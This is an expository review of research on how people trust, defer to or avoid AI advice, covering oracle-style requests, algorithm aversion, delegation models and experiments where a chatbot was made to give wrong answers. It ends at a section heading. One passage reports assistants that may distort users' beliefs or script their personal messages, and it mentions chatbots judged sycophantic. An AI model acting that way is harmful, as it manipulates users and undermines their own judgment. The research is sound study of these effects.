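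Naito and Shirado designed the chatbot to impress people. It asked them about a recent expensive purchase and their attitude to luck, summed up their personality, and finished by claiming to know what they would do next, though no AI system in any of the studies actually predicted anything. Eight exchanges with the chatbot had no more effect than the label. This is some of the best evidence for the authority view, because participants seem to have held the relevant belief beforehand.

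Naito and Shirado estimate that the AI groups in these two studies earned 10.7% to 42.9% less than if everyone had taken both boxes, depending on what the AI predicts. That estimate counts everyone in those groups who gave up the dollar, but about 18% of people also gave it up when facing a random device, so the AI label accounts for somewhat more than half of the loss.

The third study asked 303 people about imaginary situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, based on a prediction of whether you will interview elsewhere, and you must decide whether to accept another interview. Across three such stories, people gave up the extra option in 26.7% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when nobody had.

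Human experts had a larger effect than AI, so AI has no special influence on people here. This is still consistent with the claim that people grant authority in advance, because participants had not seen the experts' record either. But some participants' explanations suggest a simpler motive. One person expected the AI to screen her out if she applied for two jobs at once, although the story said that the decision was final. She may have misread the story or not believed it. Either way, she was being careful around a decision-maker, which doesn't require believing that it predicts well.

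### How much faith the choice requires

In the second study, participants also estimated the AI's accuracy after choosing but before seeing the result. On average, they thought it would match their choice about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 for people facing the random generator. Participants had received no information about accuracy, so the 12-point difference measures belief before evidence.

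This belief is modest and may not be a mistake. About 57% of people in the AI groups of the first two studies took both boxes, so a program that always predicted "both boxes" would have been right about that often without any information about the individual people.

An accuracy of 62% is also too low to justify giving up the dollar. Let $p$ be the chance that the prediction matches her choice, whatever she chooses. Even by evidential reasoning, a participant should take only Box B if

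$$3p > 1 + 3(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

At 62% confidence in the AI's prediction, taking only Box B is worth 1.86 dollars on average and taking both boxes is worth 2.14. Over 40% of participants took only Box B, but the average participant's confidence in the AI was too low to justify that choice and fell far short of near-omniscience. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020), a theoretical treatment of the same puzzle, favors taking only Box B if the player believes that the predictor's data make it "quasi-omniscient", a belief few participants can have held.

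Those who gave up the dollar also rated the AI's accuracy about the same as those who kept it. If faith in the AI had driven the choice, those who gave up the dollar should have rated its accuracy higher. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in how closely they expected their final choice to match the one they had anticipated making. Only someone who expects a close match can treat her choice as a sign of what the AI predicted. Their model, which mixes causal and evidential reasoning, fits the choices best. But it gives an 83% probability that the AI label made people reason more evidentially, which they acknowledge is not decisive.

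Other participants tried to outwit the AI. Several expected it to predict the cautious choice of taking both boxes, so they took only Box B. This was a mistake, because Box B is empty if the AI predicted that they would take both. It is also hard to call this deference, since someone who considered the AI infallible would not try to surprise it.

In the fourth study, 201 people made the choice five times and saw the result after each round. The supposed AI always predicted "only Box B" for half of them and "both boxes" for the rest. In the "both boxes" group, the share of people giving up the dollar fell over the rounds but was still 30.6% in the last one, twice the 15.3% for the random generator in the second study.

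Naito and Shirado overstate this effect when they say it persisted through five consecutive failures. Participants had seen only four results when they made their fifth choice. The AI failed only when they took Box B alone, so anyone who took both boxes saw it succeed. A person who took only Box B every time saw four wrong predictions and four empty boxes before choosing it again, but Naito and Shirado do not report how many people did this. The fourth study also had no random device for comparison, so some of the 30.6% may reflect repetition or curiosity about the other option.

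Estimates of the AI's accuracy rose by about one point per round in the group whose choices increasingly matched the prediction, and fell by slightly more than one point per round in the other group. The overall average therefore stayed near 58% throughout, even though people were learning from what they saw. They learned slowly, as they did in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues.

Across both groups, the AI's hit rate rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. People who kept finding Box B empty began to take both boxes, as the AI had predicted. An observer who saw only the hit rate might conclude that the system was learning to predict people better, so an unearned belief in an AI's powers could later seem justified.

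### Questions with no right answer

Personal questions are another way to test the authority view. A user who asks an assistant whether she should leave her partner cannot have seen it get such questions right before, because nobody can look up the answer.

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how people ask LLMs subjective personal questions. They define an oracle as an all-knowing authority on such questions. For four kinds of task, they distinguish requests for the system to make a judgment from requests for help in making one.

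| What the user is doing | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding herself or others | Interpreter: explains what a friend's curt message means | Contextualizer: lists several things it could mean |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: decides whether she was unfair | Deliberator: sets out what bears on fairness |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: picks the job she should take | Strategist: compares the options |
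| Writing to someone | Ghost-writer: decides what to say and writes it | Editor: improves her own draft |

They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to sort users' messages into these roles. Its agreement with human annotators was substantial but imperfect, about the same as the agreement among the annotators themselves. In two public collections of conversations, over 90% of the requests to interpret or judge something took the oracle form. Requests about what to do or write were split roughly evenly.

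Cheng and colleagues asked 52 Americans to run their chat histories through an analysis tool and donate the labels, so that individuals could be followed over time. The histories contained 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. The share of oracle requests rose steadily; its correlation with time was 0.80, which doesn't measure the size of the rise. Users asked more often for interpretations and decisions, and less often for a set of options. All the donors already used AI regularly for personal matters, and the assistants changed a great deal over those years.

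Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named the role they used most. As a group, the donors ranked decision-maker fourth and deliberator second, but in the logs decision-maker came first and deliberator second to last. After seeing the analysis, 35 expressed surprise and 19 said they meant to rely less on AI in this way. These results are a problem for any study that measures reliance by asking people about it. They also suggest that many people start handing over judgments without ever deciding that the assistant deserves it.

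All of these figures depend on how requests are worded. "Why do I keep procrastinating?" counts as treating the system as an oracle, while a request for common reasons for procrastination does not, though the same person might type either without a change of attitude. People also ask friends "Am I being unreasonable?" without thinking that their friends know everything. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether users believed the answers or acted on them. Several donors explained their requests by stress, self-doubt or having too many decisions to make. Someone who is tired of deciding may want any answer, even from a source they don't consider knowledgeable.

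The rise over time also counts against the claim that authority comes first. If people granted AI full authority at the outset, nearly four years of use should not have increased it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people find assistants useful on factual questions and come to expect the same certainty on personal ones. The shop owner made a similar inference from code to tax, but on personal questions no result will correct it. In one of the public collections, people who used AI at least weekly also made more oracle requests than those who did not use it regularly, which fits this explanation.

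An experiment with 520 Americans supports the authority view more directly. Participants discussed a personal decision with either an AI system or what they believed was another participant but was actually a language model playing a human. When participants thought they were talking to an AI, 20.0% of their messages were oracle requests, compared with 11.1% when they thought they were talking to a person. In the AI group, 65.4% of participants made at least one such request, compared with 51.2% in the other group.

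The difference may partly reflect manners, since it is an odd imposition to ask a stranger, but not a machine, to make your decision. Cheng and colleagues also warn that the model may have replied differently when playing a human, which could have affected what people asked. People who described AI in warmer terms beforehand were more likely to make an oracle request, so feeling comfortable with a system may matter as well as thinking it knows best.

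The system's behaviour matters too. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed three weeks of conversations between 1,015 people and a chatbot that agreed with them, contradicted them or did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the agreeable version and 5.5% to the contradicting one, compared with 4.4% to the version that did neither. Flattery alone cannot explain the increase, because contradiction had the same effect. Both versions took a definite position on the user's affairs, which may have encouraged people to ask for more.

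Requests to the agreeable version also rose significantly over the three weeks. Requests to the balanced version tended to rise too, but not significantly, so this is weak evidence of a difference between the versions.

### Displayed reasoning and epistemic authority

Part of an assistant's authority may come from the form of its answers. *Position* (2026) contrasts a search engine, which lists competing sources, with an assistant that gives one fluent answer. A person using a search engine has to decide which source to believe, but with an assistant she can leave that assessment to the system.

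Philosophers call a source an *epistemic authority* when a person substitutes its judgment for her own instead of weighing it as evidence. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) takes this strict sense from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who calls the substitution pre-emption.

Suppose a letter from the tax office has left the shop owner 90% sure he cannot deduct his home office. An assistant that is right on 80% of such questions tells him he can. If he weighs its answer against the letter by Bayes' rule, he goes from 10% to 31% sure that he can, and he doesn't claim the deduction. If he treats the assistant as an authority, he sets the letter aside, becomes 80% sure that he can, and claims it.

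Putting one's own view aside can be sensible, as when a patient defers to a good doctor who has already considered everything the patient knows. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of authority, which has two main conditions. The person must believe the source can and will help her reach the truth, and the source must in fact be in a much better position to do so than she is. An AI assistant might therefore be an authority on tax for a shop owner but not for his accountant. Granting authority before seeing evidence is risky because the person meets the first condition without checking the second.

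Lack and colleagues propose a reason why people grant AI authority before seeing evidence. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Writing these steps lets the model do more computation and improves its accuracy, but the steps do not always match the process that produced the answer. Users often see only a summary of the steps, or a label such as "analysing".

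Lack and colleagues argue that these displays make a system look like something that thinks, but that people defer to it only if they also believe it is better than they are. Everyone accepts that other people can think, but few would ask a random stranger to calculate a drug dose. The belief that the system is better comes partly from an old assumption that machines are precise and objective (closely related to what psychologists call the perfect automation schema, the expectation that a machine will hardly ever err), and partly from decades of claims that AI outperforms experts. A system that seems to have both a machine's precision and a human's understanding looks uniquely authoritative.

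Once people see a system this way, they are more likely to generalise from success on a narrow task. A clinician who has seen a model detect pneumonia on chest scans may assume it can diagnose chest conditions in general. Lack and colleagues call this a fallacy of composition. Biswas and colleagues measured the same tendency, but the explanation here is different. Users give the success so much weight because they already believe the machine is a general intelligence.

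Lack and colleagues argue for this view but ran no experiment to test it. They acknowledge that the evidence from everyday use is largely anecdotal, and they do not claim that displayed reasoning always increases deference. Their most striking example comes from a study of clinicians who saw AI advice together with explanations. When an explanation contradicted established medical facts, some, but not all, of the clinicians concluded that the model must know something they didn't. This is pre-emption in Zagzebski's sense, but the study predates today's generative systems.

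They also point out that fewer than 1% of people who see an AI summary in Google's search results click through to its sources. This example is weaker and shows little about authority, because people look up many things that are not worth checking. A direct test would be to give people the same answers with and without the displayed steps, then compare how many wrong answers they accept and what they expect of the system on unrelated tasks.

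There is also a good case for showing the reasoning. Lack and colleagues concede that describing a system as reasoning can help people use it and delegate to it sensibly, and that written steps make its output easier to steer and evaluate. Displayed steps can also expose a false premise, even if they are a poor record of the model's computation. If the assistant's steps include the claim that the shop owner rents an office in town, he can see that it has misunderstood his situation, which the answer alone would not have shown him.

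Lack and colleagues reply that people often fail to use explanations in this way. In medical studies they cite, explanations changed how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. People may accept a wrong answer even when they are given an accurate account of how the model reached it. Lack and colleagues would prefer users to judge a medical system as doctors judge a drug, by whether trials show that patients do better. They therefore want training to warn people against asking models for their reasons.

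That advice seems too broad. Lack and colleagues also cite dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, in which people without medical training relied more on AI advice when it came with explanations, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Showing the AI's reasoning may help people who can check it but mislead those who can't. A persuasive explanation is therefore much riskier for a novice asking about an unfamiliar subject than for the shop owner reading about his own office.

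### How literally to take "near-omniscience"

Hardly anyone in these studies believed that an AI knows everything. Naito and Shirado's participants put its accuracy at only about 62%. Even among the 52 donors in the study by Cheng and colleagues, who used AI heavily for personal questions, only 6 leaned towards wanting a system to answer such questions by telling them what to do. Another 22 leaned towards wanting help in reaching their own conclusion, and the rest wanted an equal balance of the two.

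*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' view of reality, shape their values or lead them to act against those values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though the rate was much higher for subjects such as relationships. In some cases, users apparently sent personal messages exactly as the assistant had scripted them. The potential for such harm grew over time, and users rated conversations more highly when that potential was greater. Because people now use assistants so widely, a rate just below one in a thousand would still mean many severe cases, nearly a thousand in every million conversations. These cases show how much an assistant can influence users, but they don't show that users believe it is never wrong.

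The mathematics experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux showed that a user can have a realistic view of a system overall and still be certain about the answer in front of her. "Near-omniscience" describes her certainty about that answer better than her view of the system. If someone had asked the shop owner whether his assistant makes mistakes, he would probably have said yes, but he still would not have checked its answer about his home office.

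## The view that the larger error is too little trust

Suppose the shop owner had caught his assistant inventing a delivery date, cancelled his subscription and gone back to paying freelancers. Nobody would tell this story as a warning, because nobody would know about the bugs the assistant would have found. Some psychologists think this is a common and serious mistake, and that people drop useful systems over errors they would forgive in a person.

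This view rests on decades of comparisons between formulas and human judges. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies, on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that formulas beat people. In a later analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour, formulas were on average 10% more accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) cite this record in *Algorithm Aversion* and ask why people so often choose the worse forecaster anyway.

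### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies. In three, participants played admissions officers at a business school. They saw eight facts about a past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast the student's percentile rank among classmates. In the other two, participants ranked American states by the number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same kinds of facts. People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and nearly twice as large in the airline task.

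Four of the studies varied what participants saw before they chose a forecaster. One group saw the model's forecasts with the true results, another saw a person's forecasts with the results, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. In the first study, the human forecasts were the participant's own, and the practice round covered 15 applicants. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten applicants, at a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result.

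People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model and a person make forecasts had seen the model do better. Even they bet on the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one study that difference was not statistically significant. Seeing a person's errors did not significantly reduce bets on the person. The pattern also held when the human forecaster was a stranger, so pride in one's own judgment cannot fully explain it.

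The effect can be modest. In the larger airline study, some participants expected the model to make more perfect forecasts than they would. Among these participants, 55% of those who had seen the model perform and make errors still bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not seen it perform.

The participants' beliefs complicate the idea that they trusted the model too little. In the first study, the control group thought the model would come within 5 percentiles 47% of the time, while people who had watched only the model make forecasts estimated 28%. The model's average winnings of $1.78 over ten forecasts imply a true figure of about 18%. Watching the model made people's estimates more accurate, but they were still too high.

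Participants misjudged how they compared with the model. Those who saw both the model and the human forecast estimated their own hit rate at 32%, but the actual rate for people in that study was about 14%. Across the five studies combined, most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. People can therefore overrate a system and still use it too little, because their reliance on it also depends on how they rate the alternative.

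### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looks like the opposite result. They gave everyone the same advice and changed only its label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, read that either an algorithm or a group of earlier participants had estimated 163 pounds, and guessed again. (The true weight was 164.) The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

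$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}}{\text{advice} - \text{first guess}}$$

Someone who starts at 143 pounds and ends at 153 has moved halfway to the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.45 when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from people. The gap was similar for forecasts of song rankings (0.37 and 0.21) and of whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 and 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and the researchers expected people to favour the human advice.

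The main difference between the two sets of experiments is feedback. Participants in *Algorithm appreciation* never learned how accurate the algorithm was. Logg and colleagues also repeated the airline study's control condition, in which participants see no track record. There, 66% chose the model over their own forecast, and 88% chose it over another participant's forecast. The two sets of findings are consistent if people favour an algorithm at first but become less willing to use it after seeing it make mistakes.

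The experiments also gave participants different choices. Those that measured weight on advice let participants give a final answer between their own estimate and the advice. Dietvorst and colleagues made participants choose one forecaster for every paid forecast, so even those willing to average their own forecast with the model's could not.

Even the people who favoured algorithms used them too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told one group that the algorithm's advice drew on the guesses of 314 people. To be accurate, participants should have dropped their own guesses almost entirely, but on average they moved only about a third of the way toward the advice. National security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. When given algorithmic advice, they made less accurate forecasts than ordinary participants did, although that comparison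 is based on three questions.

### From forecasting formulas to language models

Both papers concern simple tools. One is a statistical model with a handful of inputs, and the other is mostly an average of earlier guesses. Each does one job and produces a number that a researcher can immediately compare with the correct answer. A language model answers in prose on nearly any subject and gives arguments for its answers, and its user may not learn whether an answer was right until much later, if ever. If aversion depends on seeing errors, it should be weaker when users don't see them.

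Recent experiments show no general aversion to AI advisers, but they don't show a strong preference for them in behaviour either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, and also more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the groups. The result separates trust from reliance, but a donation has no correct answer, so it can't show whether people relied on the chatbot too little.

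A forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) comes closer to Logg and colleagues' design. Participants gave an estimated weight of 0.65 to advice from an enterprise AI and 0.55 to advice from either a personal AI or a human expert. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the experiment shows no clear preference. The setting probably matters too. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes a preregistered experiment on health advice in which participants trusted the human more, though how intuitive the advice seemed mattered most.

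None of these results shows what happens after people see a language model fail. The study by Biswas and colleagues is more relevant, because its participants saw a simulated assistant make many mistakes. They updated their beliefs more slowly than Bayes' rule prescribes, but if one visible error destroyed trust, they should have updated faster. An average over successes and failures could hide a sharper reaction to failures, and people's beliefs about an assistant may not match their choices about using it, but the result gives no sign of a general collapse in trust.

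Users also have more freedom with a chatbot than participants had with the forecasting model. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. People who use a chatbot can nearly always edit its draft or ask for another. If the finding carries over from numbers to text, that should make them more forgiving.

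### The perfect automation schema

In 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues gave an influential explanation of why people might trust a machine too much and then too little. They suggested that people hold a perfect automation schema, the belief that machines hardly ever err. People expect human advisers to make mistakes, so they find one unremarkable, but they take the same mistake by a machine as a sign that it may be broken.

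Bayes' rule shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a user thinks that a working machine errs 1% of the time and a faulty one 40%, and that a good human adviser errs 20% of the time and a poor one 40%. She starts out 90% sure that the machine works and 90% sure that the adviser is good, and then sees each make one mistake.

| | Machine | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that it is good, before the mistake | 90% | 90% |
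| Belief that it is good, after the mistake | 18% | 82% |
| Expected accuracy, before the mistake | 95% | 78% |
| Expected accuracy, after the mistake | 67% | 76% |

She switches from preferring the machine to preferring the person without making an error of reasoning. Her excessive trust and its collapse both follow from her belief that a working machine is nearly perfect.

This collapse depends on her treating machines as either flawless or useless. High expectations alone would not produce it. If she had estimated the machine's accuracy at 95%, as firmly as if she had seen 20 trials, one error would have lowered her estimate only to about 90%. A user who expects an AI system to be better at some tasks than others could see the same error as a weak spot and keep using the system for the rest.

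The evidence from Dietvorst and colleagues only partly supports the schema. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, which was far more than the 6 it managed but still well short of near-perfection. Those who watched the model cut their estimate to about 15, but still thought it more likely than a person to make a perfect forecast. In the smaller airline study, people who had watched the model said on average that it performed about as well as they had expected, so disappointment can't be the whole explanation.

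Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) offer another explanation. In seven preregistered studies, they found that people avoid algorithms that err because they assume that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from their mistakes, whereas they excuse a human error because they expect the person to improve. Stressing an algorithm's ability to learn is one way to reduce the aversion. Reich and colleagues say the assumption is often faulty, but it can be correct, since a statistical model doesn't improve until someone refits it.

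The parents in Dreyfuss and Raux's study reacted harshly to a chatbot's strange mistakes, which suggests that the kind of error matters too. A silly answer would startle both a person who believes machines are nearly perfect and a person who judges them by human standards, so the reaction alone can't show which belief someone holds.

### Distrust of other systems

When one algorithm does badly, people can also become less willing to use unrelated ones. Biswas and colleagues describe experiments in which Richardson and colleagues found this "one bad apple" effect among people who worked with several algorithms on different prediction tasks. Richardson and colleagues traced it to a fall in what they call human-AI collective efficacy, roughly the belief that people and AI can do good work together.

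This differs from the carry-over that Biswas and colleagues measured, which was between tasks done by a single assistant. Someone who has watched one system fail at grammar has much less reason to doubt a different company's tool for reading X-rays than to doubt the same system's travel plans. The inference is sometimes reasonable, because two products may share a model or a supplier, and few users know which ones do. But when the systems are independent, a poor customer-service bot can lead some people to avoid a good medical tool.

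Experiments on advice miss people who never open a tool. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites a 2026 report in which 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools in the previous month and done the task by hand, and another 33% had not used AI at all. In a different survey, 62% of employees called AI significantly overhyped, while 86% admitted they were not using it to its full potential. These figures best fit the view that people use AI too little, but they don't establish that the tools would have helped, and a worker who bypasses a tool may have good reason to. The companies behind the two surveys, WalkMe and GoTo, sell workplace software.

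### What each error costs

Deciding which error is larger requires a way to compare their costs. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. In their standard example, she succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A success is worth 8 to her and a failure costs her 6, so if the task has a chance $p$ of ending well and takes effort that costs her $c$, it is worth

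$$U = 8p - 6(1-p) - c = 14p - 6 - c$$

Handing the task over costs her no effort. Checking does, and it uncovers only some share $\phi$ of the AI's errors. She then redoes those tasks herself. If the AI's success rate is $p_a$ and hers is $p_w$, checked delegation succeeds with probability

$$p = p_a + (1-p_a)\,\phi\,p_w$$

Suppose a worker's own effort on the task lowers her payoff by 1 and she cannot spot any of the AI's errors. Doing the task herself is worth 3.5 and delegating it is worth 3.1, so she should do it herself. If she believes that the AI succeeds 70% of the time, delegating seems to be worth 3.8, so she delegates and ends up 0.4 worse off than if she had done the task herself. If she believes the rate is 60%, delegating seems to be worth only 2.4, so she still makes the right choice and does the task herself.

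Now suppose she can check the AI's work. With one of the checking abilities in the model, her best effort catches about 45% of the AI's errors. Checked delegation then succeeds about 77% of the time and is worth 3.8 to her, more than doing the task herself. If she thinks the AI is right only 60% of the time, this option seems worth 3.3, so she turns it down and loses about 0.3. If she thinks the rate is 70%, she still delegates and checks, though a little less carefully, and loses almost nothing.

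Her employer has more at stake than she does. In the standard example, the employer gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and bears 30% of the cost of her effort. The table compares the result of each mistaken belief with the result if she had known the true rate.

| Her belief about an AI that succeeds 65% of the time | She cannot check | She can catch about 45% of its errors |
|---|---|---|
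| **Succeeds 70% of the time** | Delegates unchecked; she loses 0.4 and her employer 2.3 | Delegates and checks less; she loses 0.01 and her employer 0.3 |
| **Succeeds 60% of the time** | Does the task herself; no loss | Does the task herself; she loses 0.3 and her employer 0.5 |

Too much trust is worse than too little for workers who can't check the AI's output, and the reverse is true for those who can. Huang and colleagues find the same general pattern across a wide range of abilities. When workers overestimate the AI, the output of more of them gets worse. When they underestimate it, more of them work by hand, which reduces both the harm and the benefit of using AI.

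A worker's doubt about the AI can even help her employer at her expense. If a task takes her effort valued at 1.7 and she can't check the AI's work, she is better off delegating. But if she believes the AI succeeds only 60% of the time, she does the task herself. She ends up 0.3 worse off than if she had delegated it, while her employer gains 2.1 from the better work.

These results depend on the AI being less accurate than the worker. If the AI is more accurate, handing it the task improves the result and saves effort, so doubting the AI enough to work by hand hurts both sides. Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* were in that position. The claim that people trust AI too little is therefore strongest where a system outperforms its users, or where they can easily check its work.

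Huang and colleagues also fit the model to records of clinicians reading chest X-rays. Working alone, one clinician matched the experts' labels completely on 45% of 38 cases. With the AI's help, the clinician did so on 39%, a drop of two cases, and took about a third less time. The AI alone matched the labels completely on 37%. By the model's estimate, the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to fill in the model's parameters, not as a test of the model.

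Misjudging an AI can have further effects when a worker decides how much to take on. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* models a worker with limited time who chooses how much effort to put into each project. A more capable AI lets her put less effort into each one and complete more of them. If she judges the AI correctly, total output rises as the AI gets larger. If she overrates it, she puts in too little effort, and over some range a larger AI can lower total output. If she underrates it, total output still rises, but more slowly, because she puts more effort than necessary into each project.

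A firm that pays for the AI on every project may even profit when a worker underrates it. She takes on fewer projects and puts more work into each, which can suit the firm better than the choices of an accurately informed worker. Correcting workers' beliefs is therefore particularly valuable to the firm when they overrate the AI, but may not be profitable when they underrate it. This asymmetry counts against treating too little trust as the larger error in general, though it comes from a mathematical model and not from observing workers.

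## How often people follow wrong answers

The three views lead to different predictions about how people respond to an AI's answers. If people judge AI by human standards, they should follow wrong answers most readily on questions that look easy, because they expect a capable system to get those right. If they treat AI as an authority before using it, they should follow wrong answers almost as often as right ones, starting with the first question. If they mainly trust AI too little, they should reject many right answers, especially after seeing a few wrong ones.

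### Wrong answers made to order

To test such predictions, an experimenter has to know which answers are wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) controlled which ones were wrong. They used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

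Participants could open a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the obvious but wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. Participants could question the model as much as they liked or ignore it, and they typed the final answer themselves.

In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an AI chat, which they opened for just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it, they gave the AI's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself.

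The 79.8% figure overstates the damage, because many people reach the AI's wrong answer unaided. People working alone solved only 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chat solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, counting puzzles for which they never opened it.

These figures allow a rough correction. When people opened the chat and it was right, they must have solved at least 92.7% of the puzzles. Since they averaged 71.0% overall, they can have solved only about 45% of the puzzles for which they left it closed. People working alone scored almost exactly the same, so without AI they would probably have solved about 46% of the puzzles for which they opened the chat. By the same arithmetic, they solved about 19% when they opened the chat and it was wrong.

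For every 100 wrong answers that people looked at, they followed 80. In about 27 of those cases they would otherwise have answered correctly, and only these count as overreliance. They would probably have got the other 53 wrong anyway.

The AI also made people more confident. Those with the chat rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those working alone. Some of this increase was justified, since access to the chat raised average accuracy from 46% to about 51%, even though around half of the chat's answers were wrong. But confidence rose by about 12 points, while accuracy rose by only about 5.

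People who reported more trust in AI followed more wrong answers, as the authority view predicts. However, they filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so following the AI may have raised their trust instead. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, probably because they could more often solve the puzzles themselves and see that the AI was wrong.

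Shaw and Nave also sort people's responses to the AI's wrong answers in all three experiments. They count 73.2% as surrender because the person gave the AI's answer, and 19.7% as sensible use because the person overrode it and was right. In the remaining 7.1%, the person overrode it and was still wrong. This classification depends only on what people typed, so someone who worked through the AI's explanation and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, just like someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation.

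### Discrimination and willingness to accept

Researchers separate a user's overall willingness to accept an AI system's answers from her *discrimination*, her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A simple measure of discrimination is the share of right answers she follows minus the share of wrong answers she follows. It is zero for someone who accepts everything, rejects everything or decides by tossing a coin.

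In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In the third, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right.

| Condition | Followed when AI was right | Followed when AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
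| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| Third, no money or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Third, money and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

The time limit did not have a statistically significant effect on discrimination, and a person in a hurry may type the obvious answer, which was also the wrong answer the AI gave. The negative figure therefore does not mean that hurried people preferred wrong answers.

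Money and feedback led people to follow far fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones, so they had not simply become more suspicious. This counts against the view that visible errors put people off AI, because these participants saw errors and still took its good advice. However, the figures cover only puzzles for which people opened the chat, so they would exclude anyone who stopped using it altogether.

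The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback caused the improvement. Each participant also had one puzzle without the chat, and those with money and feedback solved it 64.2% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the others. They seem to have spotted more of the AI's mistakes by trying harder to solve the puzzles themselves, which takes effort that people usually use an assistant to avoid.

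### What the rates imply for a better system

An AI that is wrong half the time is a poor model of current assistants on most everyday questions. Suppose instead that a system is right 95% of the time and a user treats 1,000 of its answers as participants did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment.

| | She follows the answer | She rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **950 right answers** | 881 | 69 |
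| **50 wrong answers** | 40 | 10 |

She still follows four in five of the wrong answers, but that now amounts to 40 in 1,000 answers. She also rejects 69 right answers, which make up about seven in eight of the 79 she rejects. In total she misjudges 109 answers, while a user who accepted everything without reading it would misjudge 50.

Her judgment is good enough to reduce the number of misjudgments only if she rejects more wrong answers than right ones. If the system is right with probability $p$, and she rejects a share $r_R$ of its right answers and $r_W$ of its wrong ones, this requires

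$$(1-p)\,r_W > p\,r_R, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{r_W}{r_W + r_R}$$

In the first experiment, people rejected 20.2% of the system's wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. At those rates, rejecting answers prevents more mistakes than it causes only if the system's accuracy is below about 73%. People who had money and feedback rejected 42.3% of wrong answers and 7.8% of right ones, which raises the threshold to about 84%. Over 1,000 answers from a system that is right 95% of the time, even these more careful people would follow 29 wrong answers and reject 74 right ones, for 103 misjudgments in total.

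The main risk from the same follow rates therefore depends on how accurate the system is. With a system that is often wrong, the main danger is overreliance, but above an accuracy of about 92%, a user with the rates from the first experiment would make more errors of underreliance than of overreliance. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system that is usually right can be the best policy.

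The calculation has two weaknesses. People would probably accept more answers, right or wrong, from a better system, and the calculation counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If the shop owner rejects a correct answer about tax, he may only waste an hour checking it, while following a wrong one could get him fined. With the first experiment's rates, a user's own judgment is worth using on a system that is right 95% of the time if following a wrong answer is about seven times as bad for her as rejecting a right one, as it often is for legal or medical questions.

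### Giving up "I don't know"

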